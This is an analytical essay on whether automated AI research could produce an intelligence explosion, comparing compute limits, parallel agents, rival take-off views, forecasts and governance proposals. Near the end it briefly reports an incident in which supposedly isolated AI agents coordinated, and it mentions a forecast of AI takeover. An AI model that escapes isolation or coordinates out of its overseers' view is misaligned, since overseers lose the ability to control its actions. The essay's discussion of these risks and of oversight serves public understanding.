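Agents also need computers to run experiments on. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 computers, each experiment occupies one of them for ten hours, and an agent can plan one experiment an hour. The computers finish 100 experiments an hour, so 100 agents can keep them all busy. Additional agents can help only by proposing better experiments than those the first 100 would have run.

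*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked on a single problem in AI design for several weeks. It spent about 90% of that time waiting for computers or training models, so infinitely fast thinking would have saved only the other 10%. More agents sharing the same computers would have made the queue longer, although they could have used the waiting time to think. This was one run on one problem, and the 90% figure doesn't separate waiting for a free computer, which more hardware would fix, from waiting for training to finish, which it might not.

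The cloud-software company SkyPilot tried adding computers instead of agents. It used autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training program, tests the change for five minutes and keeps it if it helps. With 16 graphics processors, one agent took about eight hours to reach a result that a simulation estimated would take about 72 hours with one processor. The faster run used nearly twice as many processor-hours, so some of the parallel experiments were redundant. The company has an interest in showing that more processors help, but a single agent did keep all 16 busy. This suggests that on tasks like this, computing power will limit a laboratory long before the number of agents does.

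Limited computation might not prevent an explosion, because better software reduces the computation that many experiments need, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. This helps much less if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu found that in this case extra labour achieves little without extra computation.

A surplus of agents could also improve the choice of experiments. In the example with 1,000 computers, 10,000 agents would propose 100 experiments for every one the laboratory could run. They would learn more from each experiment if they could predict which proposals were promising, but otherwise the extra proposals would be nearly useless. The benefit again depends more on the agents' judgement than on their number.

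The supply of computers can grow, too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economic loop like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe, as well as a network of industries in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive. AI could therefore also ease the shortage by helping to improve chips, though someone would still have to manufacture them.

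Past spending gives only a rough idea of how much computation matters. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computation for research in 2024, so computation made up 59% of the total. This is a little less than the two-thirds he and Ho assumed in their estimates of r. Using 59% instead would raise their highest central estimate for a world with a fixed supply of computers from about 0.6 to 0.8, still below the threshold of 1.

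Whitfill also accepts a critic's point that the ease of replacing computation with labour may not stay constant. Forecasting an explosion means applying estimates from human researchers to AI ones, and over many more orders of magnitude than the data cover. The bottleneck will be severe if each agent needs about as many experiments as a person, but it could be mild if agents can get much more from each experiment.

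### An experiment that would measure the limit

Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well AI research can be divided up, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and deadline, then measure how much more progress the larger groups made. They could find the size at which extra agents mostly repeated one another's work or got in one another's way, then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size increased.

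A group of 100 agents might make little progress in its second week because it is too large, or because it found all the easy improvements in the first week. Giving groups of different sizes the same starting program and the same fixed deadline helps separate these two causes.

He suggests using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The task resembles real AI research, and METR (2026) notes that public records of this kind make it possible to compare agents' contributions with human progress over time.

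Agents have already had some success at this contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported that two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, had spent about two weeks on a version that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 processor-hours. Both beat the human record of 2,990 steps. Claude Code's best result was 2,930, an improvement of only 2%, so the easy gains had probably already been found. The test shows that agents can contribute to this problem, but with only two agents it can't show how their contribution grows as more are added.

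METR (2026) came closer in July by comparing the returns to spending on people and on agents. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In preliminary runs that cost more than $10,000, agents were better value than people only up to a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000. This suggests that returns to spending on agents diminish quickly. But Trammell's question is about many agents working at once, and spending more on agents can also mean running a single agent for longer.

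A full version of his experiment would also need to separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of adding processors. In one set of runs, each agent could have its own processor, so larger groups could run more experiments. In another, groups of every size could share the same 16 processors. If 1,000 agents beat ten in the first set but not in the second, the extra processors would explain the advantage. A third set, in which the agents couldn't communicate, would show how much of any gain came from working together.

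Trammell's underlying paper suggests studying the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT, which needs no new runs. A large group could have found them all at the same time if most work on their own, but would have had to find them one after another if many help only after an earlier change. Karpathy's agent, for example, found about 20 improvements in its first overnight run that together cut training time by 11%. Testing each one on the original program would show how many a group of 20 agents could have found in a single round.

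## Whether collective progress would count as a take-off

Progress spread across many machines can count as a take-off. If ten million agents of human ability jointly developed AI that no human organisation could match, that would be a take-off. The dispute is about whether this will happen, how fast, and who would control it.

"Collective" can describe how agents work or who owns them. A company that runs a million cooperating agents in its own data centres has a collective workforce, but its directors can give every agent the same orders. If those agents belonged to a million different firms, nobody could direct them all. Either arrangement could produce a collective explosion, but the first would concentrate power in one company and the second would spread it across many.

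### The claim that it has begun

Evans and colleagues think it is almost certainly wrong to picture the intelligence explosion as a single ascending mind, and they write that the explosion "is already here". They see it in debates inside reasoning models, people and AI systems working together, agents that copy themselves and collaborate, and the constitutional questions these developments raise.

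Evans and colleagues give no growth rate, such as a doubling time, and no measure of how much faster AI is improving. They predict that eight billion people will interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. They also compare the growth of intelligence to the growth of a city, but a city can grow by only 1% a year for a century. Someone could accept their whole description and still expect AI to improve at an ordinary pace.

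Their main argument is that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. If that's right, we know where to look for the next jump, but not whether it has started. They could object to being asked for a growth rate, because they don't think intelligence is a single quantity. That is a fair objection to any single index of AI capability, but in an explosion something must be growing rapidly, and they don't suggest another measure, such as the number of open scientific problems solved each year.

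The heads of AI companies have made similar claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk agrees, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are in its "foothills". Axios describes the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Altman has a case under that definition, but plainly not under Hutter's, which requires infinite change in finite time.

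Anthropic's safety policy has a more exact test, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. In a filing ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic investigation, thinks Anthropic already has, because METR estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

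Read literally, the definition of an explosion that Chan and colleagues use, years of advances in months or less, would include two years of progress in 11 months, which is barely faster than METR's central estimate. They clearly mean something bigger, since they describe a qualitative shift and give a tenfold speed-up as an example, but they say a precise test is tricky and leave it for future work. It would be strange to call a single doubling of the pace an explosion, though it would matter a great deal. If the faster pace held, the AI we would otherwise have had in 2036 would arrive in 2031.

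### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the best-known debate about where a take-off would happen. Both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously. Yudkowsky expected one system to pull ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected growth to spread across an economy.

Yudkowsky argued that a system that gets better at improving itself can use each gain to find the next, so a small lead could grow until the leader no longer needed the rest of the world. He also pointed to human evolution. Our brains don't differ very much in design from those of other apes, yet only humans build rockets. A few good changes to an AI's design might therefore greatly increase what it could do.

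Hanson estimated from economic history that farming and then industry each made the economy grow between 60 and 250 times as fast as before. Another jump of that size would cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between three weeks and three months. But in the earlier jumps, no single village or factory town outgrew the rest of the world, because ideas and goods spread. He expected AI to need many tools and a lot of accumulated knowledge, so he thought projects that traded with others would beat a project that tried to make everything itself.

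A take-off spread across an economy could be fast. Hanson envisions an economy that doubles every month, which would fit decades of growth into less than a year.

Yudkowsky replied that AI systems might be too different to exchange parts, and that no mind in history had redesigned itself. Hanson thought developers would adopt common standards because sharing was so valuable.

Neither man has been proved right. AI has needed a vast store of human knowledge, as Hanson expected, and several companies have stayed close to the frontier. However, developers train large general-purpose models rather than assembling them from parts bought from rivals, which looks more like Yudkowsky's picture.

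The small gap between the leader and its rivals may also be misleading. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by four months. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the leader's advantage would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. A stable lag looks like evidence for Hanson now, but in an explosion it would give the leader something like the advantage Yudkowsky describes, unless rivals also learned to copy ten times as fast.

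### Many agents with one owner

Chan and colleagues describe a collective explosion in which millions of agents would do the research, all inside one developer and under its control. This could happen within one company because it would be driven by software improvements. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories. Chan and colleagues calculate that at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow 100-fold in months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

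The most serious objections come from their own list of frictions. A shortage of computers for experiments may rule out an explosion from software alone, and training runs can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) connects this picture to Hanson's. In the first type, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip design, and in the third, it also automates chip factories. A software explosion could be the fastest and most concentrated, because one company might already have everything required. An explosion that included chip factories would take longer to get going and would involve many firms and probably several countries. Chan and colleagues could therefore be right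 about the first year and Hanson about the next ten. But the company that won the software stage might later be able to buy or control much of the industry.

Genewein and colleagues don't choose between one machine and many. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence:

- Developers scale up computation, models and data. It's unclear how much extra ability each increase will buy.
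- Researchers find a new paradigm, such as a different kind of hardware or training. This is nearly impossible to forecast.
- Agents combine into groups that are more capable than their members, either by design or through markets. Scientists understand little about how such abilities emerge.
- AI improves AI recursively. Progress could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between.

The routes are compatible, and progress on one can help the others. For instance, cheaper computation lets a company run a larger group of agents, which might then discover a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues also give a simple argument that a group could reach superintelligence without any individual agent becoming smarter. They consider billions of human-level agents, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, and find it hard to argue that this group would not be superintelligent.

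The argument depends on a billion agents being able to work together, and Trammell's limit on parallel research is a good reason to doubt that they can. A survey that allows for every route is also hard to prove wrong, and it leaves open which route matters most, which a government or a company would want to know. Genewein and colleagues suggest that we might see a series of transformative changes instead of a single step, so there may be no one moment to call the take-off.

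### Could a laboratory do it alone?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that a data centre full of automated researchers wouldn't quickly become superintelligent, except in a few subjects such as coding. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks isolated AI systems would keep improving at their own tests without getting much better at the work those tests are supposed to represent.

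He first argues that models are good at programming because the internet contains an enormous amount of code, whereas for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model to negotiate by having it read about negotiation is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A model that learns more from each example still has this problem if there are no relevant examples.

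Simulations may not solve it either. An AI that has never run a company can't easily tell whether its simulated company behaves like a real one. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, because customers reveal what they want only when someone offers them a product. Reed notes that even in software, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. He admits that parts of his argument are guesses.

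Chan and colleagues partly answer Reed's objection. Agents that do AI research can make a change, run an experiment and see whether it worked, all within the data centre. The objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion confined to AI research and other digital work, which could still be dangerous if that work included hacking. AI companies also have customers, so their models aren't really cut off from the outside world. But if models need those customers to become superintelligent at ordinary work, a general take-off would have to involve the wider economy, as Hanson expected.

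The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of a technology from its adoption. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar speed, with people remaining in control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

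This argument is strong against sudden change in hospitals or construction, but much weaker against sudden change inside an AI company, which can adopt its own invention the same day. Axios draws the same distinction, reporting that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories might take far longer to change daily life. Narayanan and Kapoor's view rules out an intelligence explosion only if slow adoption elsewhere also holds back AI research, as it would if Reed is right about where useful data comes from.

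Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) raises doubts about the laboratories themselves by examining how AI performs on real work at Google and OpenAI. After an adjustment in the models' favour, the longest tasks they completed 80% of the time would have taken a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap, because an expert in a particular area can be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR times on its tasks.

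Even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. Chan and colleagues report that the length of METR's tasks has doubled about every three months since 2024, and at that rate AI would close the gap in less than two years. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more damaging. It rests on the length of real tasks at OpenAI, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

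His figures measure what AI can do alone, though. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and the company still roughly doubled its pace. The fact that AI can only do short tasks unattended is good evidence that research isn't close to full automation, but not that AI has had little effect on progress.

### Forecasts after the METR report

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

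By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were much more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they infer from METR's report that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. This doesn't contradict the earlier assessment, because AI progress can be behind the scenario overall and still accelerate sooner than the scenario predicted.

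Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

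They used several methods, and most gave dates in 2027. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gave July or September, while extending employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The runs of their main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up had a median of February 2027. Adding an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026 made the forecasts later.

Projections from those two estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the multiplier rises by another 0.5 every six months, it reaches 2.7 in November 2027. If it grows by the same percentage every six months, it reaches 3.4. If the part above 1 keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, as it did when it went from 0.2 to 0.7, the multiplier reaches 9.6. All three curves fit both estimates exactly, but the first would be a modest acceleration, while the last would be close to the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe.

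Cotra similarly finds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, which supports the faster forecasts. However, METR studied only one company. Lifland and colleagues had also given the speed-up less than a 4% chance in even their most aggressive model, so the model they now rely on had just failed badly. They acknowledge this, and say they published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent.

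Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people should expect faster progress, but worries that some are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants a pause and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

### The positions compared

The last column of the table gives an observation that would make each view less likely.

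| View | What interacts | What grows | How fast | Who controls it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | People, agents and institutions | Collective intelligence | No rate given | Many people and bodies | Connected agents do no better than isolated ones at equal compute |
| Genewein and colleagues, group route | Agents that form a larger agent | The group's abilities | Uncertain | A designer, or nobody in a market | Gains stop as groups get larger |
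| Chan and colleagues | Agents inside one developer | Software and the AI workforce | Tenfold pace in about 1.5 years after full automation, if returns hold | One company, unless governments act | AI does all the research and the pace doesn't rise |
| Lifland and colleagues | Automated researchers in a leading company | Research ability | Superhuman researcher in 2027 | The company, if it keeps control | AI's contribution stays near 1.7-fold throughout 2027 |
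| Yudkowsky | Parts of one system | Its ability to improve itself | Perhaps weeks or less | Its builder, or nobody | Rivals keep up during a rapid acceleration |
| Hanson | Firms and machines that trade | The whole economy | Doubling in weeks or months | No single owner | One laboratory outgrows everyone else |
| Reed | Models and real users | Skill at work outside coding | As fast as deployment allows | AI companies and owners of data | An isolated laboratory's AI excels at unfamiliar real work |
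| Narayanan and Kapoor | People and AI tools | Productivity | Decades | People and existing institutions | Most industries reorganise around AI in a few years |
| Naam | Researchers and AI tools | Research output | Faster, without a runaway | AI companies | Real task lengths start doubling every few months |

Defining "explosion" with a number can help show which disagreements are about words. Suppose everyone agreed to use the word only for progress that stays at least ten times as fast as before. Evans and colleagues and Altman would have to stop claiming that the explosion is here, but they wouldn't have to change their minds about anything that is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a tenfold speed-up in software research and still predict decades of slow adoption.

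Some disagreements would remain under any definition of a take-off. Chan and colleagues would still disagree with Naam about what happens when AI does more of the research. Hanson and Yudkowsky would still disagree about whether the leader's discoveries spread, and Reed would still doubt that skill at AI research brings skill at everything else.

Most of these positions don't address the factual question of how much of the speed-up comes from agents working together. The explosion that Chan and colleagues describe would still happen if a million isolated agents did the research just as well. The one that Evans and colleagues describe would not, because they think interaction is the source of the new intelligence.

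### Rules for populations or visibility into companies?

Evans and colleagues want developers to work on "institutional alignment", which means building rules into the roles that agents fill. A court works because judges, lawyers and jurors have well-defined jobs, whoever does them, and agents that check payments or approve experiments could have well-defined jobs too. Developers usually align a model by having people rate its answers and training it to give answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they don't think it can scale to billions of agents.

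They also want AI systems to check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, while the courts' AI tests whether the government's risk assessments are constitutional. People would also fill some of the roles.

This depends on the agents being different enough to catch one another's mistakes. If three independent checkers each miss 10% of frauds, only 0.1% get past all three. But copies that all miss the same frauds still let 10% through, even if one is called a judge and another a lawyer.

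Chan and colleagues first want governments to consider making the few companies that are automating AI research report how much of it AI does, how quickly software is improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would help governments estimate whether progress can keep accelerating. Outside auditors might also work inside the companies, as nuclear inspectors do in power plants.

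The Anthropic investigation illustrates why voluntary disclosure may not be enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company had the right to remove any non-public information, so the public has to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic withheld. In ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that outsiders struggle to see how fast progress is, because most of the research happens inside the companies. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid Anthropic's worry about helping competitors, provided the regulator could keep them confidential.

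Chan and colleagues' second priority is being able to slow or steer an explosion. Governments might limit how fast capabilities can increase, require companies to isolate automated researchers from the internet, or prepare ways to verify an international agreement. The third priority is helping society adapt, with emergency plans, better defences against engineered diseases and safeguards on governments' own use of AI. Lifland and colleagues go further and want an industry-wide pause now, followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman researcher.

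Rules for agents and visibility into companies mostly don't conflict. Evans and colleagues argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, which is a good reason to want outside auditors at Anthropic or OpenAI. Chan and colleagues want AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government, which fits Evans and colleagues' argument. A company with a million agents also needs rules for how they deal with one another. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents coordinated, was a problem both of rules for agents and of visibility into a company.

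They could conflict over how many developers there should be. Inspectors can watch three companies much more easily than 300, so a government that wanted to monitor developers might license only a few. That would remove some of the rivals that Evans and colleagues rely on to check one another. Chan and colleagues recognise a related danger, that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI to a few firms and would rather make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

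The choice also depends on where a take-off would happen. Inspecting the leading laboratories would miss much of an explosion that spread through thousands of firms using open models. Rules for markets of agents, on the other hand, wouldn't cover research that one company does in private. If Reed is right, the focus on what companies do internally may be entirely misplaced, and hospitals, manufacturers and other owners of useful data have more influence over AI progress than they realise.

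Time may matter more than any of this. AI companies already collect many of the figures that Chan and colleagues want, so a reporting rule could start to work fairly soon after a government passed it. But courts, markets and auditors for billions of agents would take years to build and test. If the forecasts for 2027 are even roughly right, these institutions won't be ready unless people start building them before knowing whether they'll be needed.
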